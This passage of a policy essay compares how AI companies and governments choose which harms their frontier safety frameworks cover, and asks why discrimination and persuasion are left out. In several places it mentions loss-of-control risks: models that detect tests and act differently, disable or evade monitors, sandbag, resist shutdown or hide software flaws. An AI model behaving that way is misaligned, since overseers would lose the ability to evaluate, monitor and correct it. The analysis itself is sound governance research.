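| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Helps anyone create a known threat | Only work that makes the model safer |

OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored "medium" for persuasion. It expected such a model to significantly help people produce biased journalism and run ordinary scams, and compared its effect to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o, which it had released in May, just inside "medium" for persuasion and kept it on the market.

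On paper, OpenAI was no more lenient about persuasion than about weapons, since the same rule applied to both. But the kinds of manipulation that people already encountered, such as scams and slanted articles, fell within the grades that allowed release. OpenAI would hold a model back only for something much larger, such as the power to change a national election.

Persuasion does badly on all three of Swierstra's tests. Its damage is hard to quantify, people disagree about when it is wrong, and it works through the persuaded person's own choices. OpenAI gave it thresholds anyway, so the if-then design did not by itself rule out soft harms. But the higher grades would have been hard to apply, because it is unclear how a tester would recognize persuasiveness equal to that of a "country-wide change agent".

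Karnofsky later proposed a more concrete test, in which experts in persuasion would use a model to win votes and researchers would compare the cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. He thought the damage from a manipulated election was hard to quantify but plausibly large enough to justify a threshold. OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in 2025.

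OpenAI gave practical reasons for dividing risks into categories. Specialists could design the tests for each one, and the company could apply safeguards to one danger without restricting everything else. It described the four categories as the minimum needed to catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and called its thresholds speculative. It mentioned bias only as another area it was investing in.

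### Google DeepMind and the order of events

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on May 17, 2024. Its four domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development, which covers AI that speeds up the creation of more powerful AI. In each domain, DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. These abilities became seven thresholds. One was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly protected organizations. If a model approached a threshold before safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause its development or release, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to keep it from crossing the threshold without them.

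DeepMind gave a reason for each threshold but said little about why it had picked these four domains, except that its early research suggested future models were most likely to pose risks there. It left chemical, radiological and nuclear risks for a possible later version, although it was already testing for them. It also postponed covering the risk of AI systems acting against humans, a central concern of the AI safety community, so the framework did not simply adopt that community's priorities.

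In December 2024, more than a year after Anthropic's first policy, Karnofsky observed that companies had published their thresholds "with little explanation of how they were arrived at". He did not blame them, because thorough research could have taken years, and the companies would have had no rules in the meantime. He suggested five criteria for choosing a threshold:

- there is a plausible threat model
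- the necessary safeguards could be difficult to put in place
- without them, there is a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion
- the description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test
- the ability might emerge fairly soon.

Karnofsky applied these criteria to four domains that covered nearly all earlier proposals, including the companies' own. To that extent, the list of risks came before the criteria, as one would expect from the historical explanation. Anthropic and DeepMind had given some reasons from the start, but neither had published a comparison of catastrophic and social harms that would explain their choice of risks.

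The damage criterion gives a reason for leaving out fraud, which is common in records of AI incidents. Karnofsky expected banks to respond to the first cases by improving their defenses, often with the same AI technology, before the losses became too large. A similar argument applies to cyberattacks, because defenders can also use AI to find and repair the flaws that hackers exploit. Karnofsky recognized this, and thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of the other risks. He still kept two cyber thresholds in his provisional list because such damage was at least plausible.

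Some people in AI safety think the frameworks are too narrow even for catastrophic risks. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that companies guard against the dangers they can already describe and don't estimate the risk from everything else. It compares this to crossing a minefield while avoiding only the mines one can detect. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers disaster the most likely result of superintelligence. If the argument is right, requiring a well-understood threat model excludes some extreme risks as well as social ones, as we would expect if companies apply the requirement consistently.

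### Who shaped the frameworks

The three frameworks share several sources. Anthropic wrote its policy in the spirit of work by METR and Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei in 2016. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise and cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, along with guidance from the British government.

Many of the methods came from security. For each possible weapon, Anthropic planned to identify who might attack, their goal, and the vulnerability they would exploit. It asked biosecurity specialists to help with its threat models and tests. Both Anthropic and DeepMind drew on work at RAND, a research organization with long ties to the American military, to prevent the theft of model weights. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* recommends several layers of protection for AI, like those used in nuclear power and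 aviation, but this similarity doesn't prove that the companies borrowed from those industries.

The availability of tests can't fully explain which risks the companies chose. By 2023, researchers had been testing software for bias for years, whereas METR called the science of testing AI for catastrophic risks "very new". Anthropic had to develop tests for biological weapons with outside experts. The companies chose the harms they most wanted to prevent and then tried to build tests for them.

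DeepMind's acknowledgements give the clearest record of who worked on a framework. Two of the eight people who developed its framework, Lewis Ho and Seb Farquhar, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the 2023 paper that left out discrimination. Allan Dafoe, one of the senior staff who led the work, had also co-written that paper. Four people who co-wrote DeepMind's much broader list of 21 risks, including Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins, are among the 26 thanked for contributions.

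The framework resembles the work of the people who developed it, as expected if the historical explanation is right. But DeepMind may have chosen those people because it had already decided to focus on extreme risks. Gabriel and Hawkins had also co-written both earlier papers, so the groups behind the two lists overlapped.

### The Seoul commitments and a wider scope

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. According to the text quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, each company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and explain how it chose those thresholds. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. These provisions don't specify which risks count as severe, so a company could have set a threshold for large-scale discrimination.

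Four more companies joined later, and twelve had published frameworks by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks focused on weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates research or escapes control. The chipmaker NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, chose a wider scope that included risks specific to certain uses. NVIDIA listed "unlawful discrimination at-scale" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Cohere counted illegal discrimination as a harmful output and also covered malware and child sexual exploitation.

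Both companies limited the category to illegal discrimination. This avoids much of the disagreement over what fairness requires, because legislatures and courts have already decided which discrimination is illegal. NVIDIA also made its risk categories depend partly on a model's intended use, which helps because a general-purpose model may discriminate in one job and do no harm in another.

The NVIDIA and Cohere frameworks show that a company can include discrimination alongside catastrophic risks, but not that it can apply equally strict rules to both. By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, and NVIDIA and Cohere were among the three that did not. Neither set conditions for halting a release, although NVIDIA set some for halting development. Two cases are too few to tell whether a wide scope is difficult to combine with strict stopping rules or whether these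 companies simply preferred looser rules for every risk.

### Ethics and safety teams both lose ground

While companies were writing these rules, several were cutting the staff who worked on social harms. Twitter laid off most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

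The Twitter and Microsoft cuts came before the open letters of 2023, so the letters can't have caused them. Both cuts were part of much larger layoffs, which suggests saving money was at least one motive. The companies lost people who might have argued for release rules on bias.

Safety researchers also lost influence. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". So commercial pressure didn't consistently favor people worried about catastrophe over people worried about bias. But OpenAI's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks stayed in force after the team was dissolved, while the ethics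 teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta left behind no comparable rule against releasing a biased model.

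## Companies state their criteria for leaving harms out, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, the largest AI companies had rules for holding back a dangerous model, but they had said little about why the rules covered weapons and cyberattacks but not discrimination. Meta and OpenAI gave fuller reasons in early 2025, when each published a list of conditions that a risk must meet before the company's framework applies. Readers can apply those conditions to any harm and compare the result with the company's decision, which makes it easier to tell whether principle or history explains why some harms are covered and others are not.

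### Where OpenAI's five criteria came from

Meta (2025) published its first framework in February, to keep the promise it had made at Seoul. Meta applies the framework only to risks that meet four conditions:

- plausible: Meta can trace how the outcome would come about and simulate at least one scenario along the way
- catastrophic: the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible
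- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair them.

OpenAI published five criteria ten weeks later and said in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed them. It kept three of Meta's conditions with small changes. It replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also added "measurable", meaning that OpenAI can find or build tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for harm.

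Both companies narrowed their scope for practical reasons. Meta wanted a framework its staff could carry out, and preferred to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than spread its effort over many theoretical risks. OpenAI wrote that it had set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. These are sensible aims for a rule that can stop a release, because the people who apply it need to know what to test for and can't treat every flaw as an emergency.

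However, OpenAI published its criteria sixteen months after it chose its original four risk categories. Meta describes starting from the outcomes it wants to prevent, and it presents its four conditions as a clarification of how it chose those outcomes. If the historical explanation is right, we would expect the list to come first and the criteria afterwards. But OpenAI also changed its list when it published the criteria, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted to defend the old one.

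### Agreement across cultures

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. The paper describes four features of the risks that best suit a safety framework. First, the model adds to the risk from existing tools. Second, the possible harm is severe and large in scale, which the Forum takes to mean severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. Third, there is a credible pathway to the harm, even if the event is unlikely. Fourth, the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible, so developers may not have time to react.

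The Forum described its own members' practice, so its agreement with Meta and OpenAI is not independent support for their criteria. Its list is still useful for comparing the industry's reasoning with Swierstra's three tests of a hard impact.

| Subject of the condition | Swierstra's hard impacts | OpenAI | Meta | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Quantifiable | Measurable | Scenarios that Meta can simulate | No condition |
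| Agreement that the harm is bad | Required | No condition | No condition | A remark, but no condition |
| Cause | The technology directly causes the harm | Plausible pathway | Plausible pathway | Credible pathway |
| Size | No condition | Severe | Catastrophic | Severe and large in scale |
| Novelty | No condition | Net new | Net new | More risk than from existing tools |
| Speed and repair | No condition | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

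Swierstra's account has no criteria for how large a harm is, whether it is new or whether it can be repaired, which are three of OpenAI's five criteria. A harm can therefore be easy to count, plainly wrong and directly caused, like a burn from a faulty kettle, and still fall outside OpenAI's framework.

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to requiring that people agree a harm is bad, which neither Meta nor OpenAI requires. To explain why some risks suit safety engineers' methods, such as fixed thresholds, it writes that countries generally acknowledge these risks and that international laws or norms may already apply to them. It adds that for other AI risks, "cultural factors might shape how they are perceived".

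This description fits chemical and biological weapons, which international treaties ban. It is less true of AI that acts against its developers' intentions, which the Forum includes among its agreed domains but also calls entirely novel. Discrimination is also more than a matter of local custom, since the United Nations adopted a convention against racial discrimination in 1965. Governments disagree more about what counts as discrimination than about what counts as a nerve gas attack, so the Forum has identified a real difference of degree, but that difference doesn't neatly separate the harms its members cover from the ones they leave out.

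The Forum also points to how governments define disasters. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The American disaster agency, FEMA, gives no figures, but its definition of a catastrophe includes disruption that severely affects "national morale" or the functions of government. That definition therefore covers some effects that AI companies would usually treat as soft.

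### A hiring tool that costs 20,000 people a job

An invented case shows what each criterion does. Suppose one company sells hiring software that runs on a language model, and a bias in the model costs 20,000 people a job each year. Each of them loses $15,000 in pay before finding other work:

20,000 × $15,000 = $300,000,000 a year

Apart from its size, the case is plausible in OpenAI's sense, because the path from the model to the lost jobs is short and easy to describe. The bias can also be measured by testing the model with the same CV under different names. Bias is a tendency rather than an ability, but this alone can't disqualify it, because OpenAI considers a model's "propensity" as well as its ability in two of its research categories, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards.

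The hiring tool clearly does not meet the severity criterion. Losing a job offer is not a death or a grave injury, and the financial loss is far below OpenAI's threshold. How far below depends heavily on which OpenAI document one uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, the same figures as in California's law.

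| Document | Lowest reading of the financial bar | Size of the bar compared with the hiring loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | $200 billion | About 670 times as large |
| Frontier Model Forum | $20 billion | About 67 times as large |
| OpenAI's legal framework of 2026 | $1 billion | About 3 times as large |

OpenAI's two thresholds for catastrophic risk differ by a factor of at least 200. The company acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The difference means that the facts alone don't determine the right threshold. Someone has to choose it, and that choice affects how close an ordinary social harm comes to qualifying.

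The hiring tool probably fails the test of novelty too. OpenAI asks whether someone could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021, and employers were rejecting people unfairly long before then, sometimes with software. Amazon had built and abandoned its biased recruitment program years earlier. But the criterion also covers the scale, the cost and the person responsible, so one could argue that the tool passes. People could already make biological weapons before 2021, but it would be new for a novice to do it. Similarly, it might be new for a small firm to screen 10,000 applicants in an afternoon for almost nothing, with the same bias in every decision.

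Whether a harm is new is more useful for judging where AI makes the world more dangerous than for deciding what a company owes its customers. A food company is responsible if its products poison people, even though food poisoning is not new. Similarly, the makers of hiring software are responsible if it treats people unfairly, whether or not human recruiters used to do the same.

The last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, gives the best reason for treating the hiring tool differently from a pathogen. The lost jobs add up over months, and once someone finds the bias, the developer can change the model, employers can stop using it, and a court can award compensation, whereas nobody can recall a pandemic virus. If a company can stop a harm partway, waiting for evidence does much less damage, and a rule that blocks the release is harder to justify.

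This argument depends on somebody finding the bias. A rejected applicant usually can't see how the software scored everyone else, so many of the 20,000 would never know they had a claim. A repairable harm may last for years because nobody is checking for it.

OpenAI's criteria therefore exclude the hiring tool mainly because the loss is too small and too easy to repair, and perhaps because it isn't new. The difficulty of measuring bias, the usual complaint about soft harms, has little to do with the exclusion. Neither does disagreement about values, because rejecting people for their race or sex is already illegal in many countries. The hiring case is a fairly hard harm by Swierstra's tests.

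### Adding up years and companies

A critic could reply that $300 million is the wrong figure because it covers only one tool for one year. If 100 companies sold tools that each did the same damage, the loss would be $30 billion a year. The total would pass the Frontier Model Forum's threshold within a year and reach $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold, in the seventh year. Losses on that scale would also mean that AI was unfairly depriving two million people of a job every year, a claim that would need strong evidence.

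Added together, the losses count as severe, so the severity criterion no longer excludes the case. But they take almost seven years to build up, which gives courts, regulators and developers a long time to step in. The harm therefore still doesn't qualify as instantaneous or irremediable, unless nobody notices it or the people who do have no power to act.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the total loss. OpenAI applies its thresholds to one model at a time, and the 100 tools might run on models from several developers, each responsible for only part of the loss. Kasirzadeh makes a similar point, that models below the threshold could together do catastrophic damage. But if most of the tools ran on the same model, its developer would be better placed than any single employer to see the whole pattern and correct it.

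Four such tools would together cost $1.2 billion a year, which is high enough to count under OpenAI's legal framework, but the framework also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". Thousands of employers making separate decisions don't look like one incident, although a lawyer might argue that a faulty update to one model is a single incident, however many people it affects.

A further problem with the $300 million figure is that OpenAI doesn't explain whether its "economic damage" includes losses that are somebody else's gain. When the software rejects a qualified woman, an employer hires someone else, who gains roughly what she loses. An economist who counted only society's net loss might find very little damage, and the total would then miss the injustice of who loses and why.

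Meta does include such losses when criminals cause them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, lists mass fraud, extortion and scams among its catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity. In its scenario, AI chooses the victims, writes the messages and builds false relationships before taking the victims' money. The AI could run tens of thousands of realistic accounts and move the proceeds through chains of banks and digital wallets faster than human criminals can.

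Mass scams, like the hiring case, are an old problem that AI could make larger and cheaper. In both, the harm builds up victim by victim, through losses that are each small by the standards of a catastrophe. In a scam, the thief gains what the victim loses, and banks can sometimes recover the money. It isn't obvious that scams are instantaneous or irremediable in a way that discrimination isn't.

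The difference may be size, but Meta gives no number for "significant financial loss". Another difference is that scammers mean to do harm, whereas most employers who buy a biased tool don't. Meta's method is suited to finding people like scammers. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, companies adapted threat modeling from cybersecurity and national security, where analysts begin by asking who might attack and how. Meta and OpenAI both mention the "threat actor" in their definitions of what is net new. An analyst who starts from attackers will find terrorists, hackers and fraudsters, but will easily miss an employer with a biased tool.

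This supports the historical explanation, since the tools the authors had seem to have shaped their list. That explanation is incomplete, because Meta also covers the loss of control over AI, which needs no human attacker. Meta may also have better evidence about scams than its competitors do, because it runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and has good reason to study scams on them. Karnofsky, who doesn't run a social network, had left fraud out because he expected banks to improve their defenses. Authors in different positions ranked the same harm differently, as the historical explanation predicts, though one example is weak evidence.

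### Whether catastrophic risks meet the criteria

If the criteria guide the companies' decisions, the companies should also remove catastrophic risks that don't meet them. OpenAI did this with nuclear and radiological weapons. Its 2023 framework covered these together with chemical and biological weapons, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, where they have no threshold. It explained that most of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI also couldn't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons and tests whether they do.

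OpenAI also demoted two risks that matter a great deal to the AI safety community: a model's ability to act alone over long periods, and its ability to copy itself and resist being shut down. Both had belonged to a tracked category, "model autonomy", but OpenAI now judged that its threat models for them were not mature enough. OpenAI lowered the priority of nuclear risks and loss of human control because it could not yet test for them properly, even though either could be terrible. This is the best evidence so far that the criteria affect which risks get priority, separately from how severe the harm would be.

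OpenAI applied its criteria less strictly to a third part of model autonomy, AI that speeds up AI research, which it made a separate tracked category called "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High threshold there if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That would not itself hurt anyone, but OpenAI worries that progress could become so fast that people lose track of new dangers, with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Its plausibility criterion requires an identifiable path to a severe harm, which is difficult to find when the consequences are hard to predict. OpenAI also describes the risk as only "potentially" irremediable.

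To include a harm in its framework, Meta requires a path to a catastrophic outcome and a scenario that it can simulate. When it added loss of control in 2026, it did not list the possible catastrophes, because many of them may be impossible to foresee. It chose instead to test for two earlier failures. Developers might lose the ability to evaluate a model before release, for example because the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. They might also lose the ability to monitor it in use, because it disables the monitors or learns to avoid them. In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended.

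This approach makes sense because many possible disasters would involve the same few failures, so a company that guards against those failures doesn't have to predict the disaster. But it is a looser standard than Meta set for other risks. One could equally argue that if many employers rely on biased models and nobody can detect the bias, serious social damage will eventually follow. Meta would presumably require a specific path from the bias to a catastrophe, though it waived that requirement for loss of control.

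Meta and OpenAI can reasonably defend the exception by arguing that a small chance of permanently losing control of AI could outweigh a great deal of ordinary harm. But this defense allows the size of the possible loss to make up for weakness on the other criteria, although both companies present each criterion as a separate condition that a risk must meet.

The requirement for measurement also favors harms that a company has already worked on. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". OpenAI has mature tests in biology because it spent years and money building them. A harm that nobody at the company has tried to measure will look unmeasurable and so stay out of the framework. This can't explain why bias is left out, because researchers had been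 building tests for it since the 2010s, but it matters more for persuasion.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

Persuasion was the only one of the framework's four original categories that OpenAI removed entirely. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess its models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, swing elections or produce effective propaganda.

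OpenAI said it left out the risks of persuasion mainly because they did not fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm, and because many of them need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its work on such solutions, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It also cited its research on users' emotional well-being and on preventing bias in its products.

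The appeal to society is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI also wants society to help with weapons. It promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness under its Critical threshold for biology, and to better policies and tools for defense under its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI keeps thresholds alongside public measures in both categories, but it replaced the persuasion threshold with public measures.

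OpenAI had a stronger case on severity if it meant the models it had in 2025. It had rated GPT-4o only "medium" for persuasion and released it. The new framework also dropped the "low" and "medium" grades for every risk, because they had played no practical part in OpenAI's decisions. So removing persuasion did not allow the release of any model that the old rules had blocked. But the public lost a test for persuasion before each major release and a promise about what would happen if the score rose.

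However, a framework of this kind is supposed to deal with dangers before they arrive, and in 2023 OpenAI had already defined "critical" persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A model with that power could plausibly contribute to severe harm, which is all that OpenAI requires of a research category. Nuclear weapons, self-copying AI and persuasion all failed the full criteria, but OpenAI put only the first two on its research list.

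Mass persuasion might be irremediable. Most victims of an ordinary disaster want help, but people persuaded by an AI model may see nothing to put right and may oppose anyone who tries to restrict it. If the model has also persuaded the officials who could intervene, or the voters who choose them, the usual way of correcting a mistake no longer works. This argument is speculative, since nobody had shown that a model could persuade people this strongly, but it is no more speculative than the argument for tracking AI that improves itself.

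The best defense of the removal came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to test before release and is more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion also has good uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, though the same skill could presumably spread them. A company that made its models less persuasive would lose both uses.

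But biological knowledge can be used for good or harm too, since what helps someone develop a drug can also help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI responded with filters and access controls, and kept its threshold for biology. The difficulty of testing is a stronger reason to treat persuasion differently. A laboratory trial can show whether a novice grew a microbe, but a researcher measuring mass persuasion has to separate AI's influence on millions of people from that of friends, newspapers and politicians. This justifies leaving persuasion out of the tracked categories, but it doesn't explain why persuasion is missing from the research list, which exists for severe risks that OpenAI can't yet measure.

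Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states than to others. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might lower the priority of a risk just as their models were getting closer to posing it. Oren Etzioni, who had dismissed fears of superintelligence in 2016, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI's only motive was revenue.

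Etzioni's suspicion is hard to test, but if commercial pressure influenced the revision, it would have affected more than persuasion. In the same revision, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards for weapons and cyberattacks if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit the exception, but competition could now weaken safeguards even against catastrophic harms.

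### Where the excluded harms go

The companies still consider the harms that they leave out. In its 2026 framework, Meta writes that even a catastrophic harm may fail the framework's conditions because it unfolds gradually or people can partly repair it. Meta says that such harms "remain serious", and it deals with them through other safety processes.

One of those other processes is a risk review that every new Meta product must pass before launch. Meta also promises to publish a model spec, as OpenAI does, and to report how well each model follows it. The spec's planned contents include honesty, refusing harmful requests, reasonable care, and accepting shutdown. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a 2026 model, presents tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as the evidence for the launch decision under the framework. It then covers the safety of the model's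 content and its general behavior as additional considerations outside the framework.

OpenAI's equivalent documents are its Model Spec and usage policies. These can be strict; OpenAI bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. But usage policies mostly restrict customers, and they apply after release. An employer who breaks a rule against unlawful discrimination may lose access to the model. The rule doesn't specify what OpenAI should do if the model itself ranks women lower for an employer who has followed every instruction.

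OpenAI put manipulation back into an official document in 2026 because the law required it. Its legal framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes interference in elections. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for the first three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

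OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory too, yet it wrote them out in full, with examples. One describes a model that can hide flaws in software well enough to survive expert review. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish provisional tiers for an immature science for loss of control but not for manipulation. Thresholds for manipulation are possible, since Anthropic has them in its own legal framework and Google DeepMind has added one to its safety framework. However, Anthropic's test on simulated people was inconclusive, which is a reason OpenAI might hesitate.

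A legal duty brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents, which is useful evidence about what raises a harm's priority and fits the historical explanation's prediction. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and it didn't report that new findings had changed its mind. The lawmakers may have had good evidence of their own, however.

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* introduced Meta's current framework in April 2026. OpenAI had already announced that it would revise its 2025 framework but was still applying it in September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level. The table compares these two documents with OpenAI's legal framework.

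| | OpenAI's safety framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's legal framework (May 2026) | Meta's framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar for inclusion | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident | "Large scale, devastating" effects, with no number |
| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks (including mass scams), loss of control |
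| Risks without thresholds or tiers | Nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-copying, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation | Further loss-of-control scenarios |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Included as harmful manipulation | Not one of the three domains |
| Discrimination | Outside the framework | Not one of the four risks | Not one of the three domains |

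The thresholds in these documents are often inexact, and companies accept that when the harm is grave enough. Meta, for example, says that before releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities, it might test whether the model refuses to help with biological weapons. The model would have to respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around its safeguards. Nothing in biology makes 40% the right figure, and Meta says it may set a higher one where a model's abilities or its use could increase the risk. In 2021, DeepMind's researchers hesitated to say what score should count as a failure for bias. Companies could set a threshold for bias in the same way, by starting with a figure that they can raise later.

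Companies keep a good deal of discretion over what their thresholds mean, and the rules can also become more flexible over time. In 2025 Meta labeled its Critical level "Stop development" and its High level "Do not release". By 2026 it had changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also made the levels easier to reach. A model no longer has to "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario to count as Critical; it can be enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one.

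The criteria give companies a reason not to block a release over every biased score, but they leave room for other commitments. If bias is a lower priority because people can repair the damage, a developer could promise to look for that damage and repair it. Every few months, it could audit the hiring tools that run on its model, publish the results, and withdraw the model from that use if the gap between groups passed a stated figure. OpenAI makes a similar argument for preferring to monitor manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand, but neither its 2025 framework nor its legal framework sets a level of observed manipulation that would require it to withdraw a model.

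## Governments separate bias from security risks, 2023 to 2026

Governments now sort AI's harms much as companies do. In 2023, British and American officials still treated bias as part of AI safety, but by mid-2025 both governments had told their AI testing institutes to concentrate on security. Three American states then passed laws on catastrophic risk that do not cover discrimination.

### "Frontier AI" at Bletchley

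Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic ones, but gave the summit itself a much narrower scope. The summit would cover "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones, along with a few specialized systems that might be dangerous. It would concentrate on the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control.

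When four AI companies launched the Frontier Model Forum in July, they had defined "frontier" models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, critics suspected the companies of trying to keep their current products free of regulation. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, called "frontier" "an undefinable moving-target term". The British definition partly addressed the concern about current products because it included models that match the best existing ones. But it left out most of the software already making decisions about people, since a program can rank job applicants unfairly without being nearly as capable as those models.

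Officials wrote that misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. They pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that they gave similar reasons at the time. They argued, in effect, that bias matters but other bodies were already dealing with it. That was a sensible basis for planning a two-day meeting of about 100 people, but it doesn't settle what a permanent institute should work on. At first, the government wanted its own institute to cover much more.

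The summit's limits were also looser in practice. The UK government's (2023) discussion paper for the summit covered misuse, social harms and loss of control, and its reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized the pause letter for neglecting present harms. The attending countries were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, the last of which is a soft harm. The UK government reported that they had also noted risks "beyond frontier AI, including bias and privacy". It is hard to see why bias was classed as beyond frontier AI, since an employer can use the most advanced model available to sort CVs.

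Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised that a new AI Safety Institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as Computer Weekly reported. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for its early tests:

- abilities that could help criminals and attackers
- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and psychological harm
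- the security of AI systems and their safeguards
- loss of control.

The institute planned to study some social effects after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. It also hoped to develop ways to measure "diffuse and hard-to-measure" effects. Officials therefore treated the difficulty of measuring soft harms as a research problem, not yet as a reason to leave them out. The institute could not block a release over any of the four areas, so bias and weapons had the same status.

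### Britain takes bias out of its institute's work

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could be used for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

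Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The 2023 plan contradicts him on the institute's official remit, because it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. He may still have been right about how the staff spent their time, since the plan only described what early tests would "likely" cover, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start.

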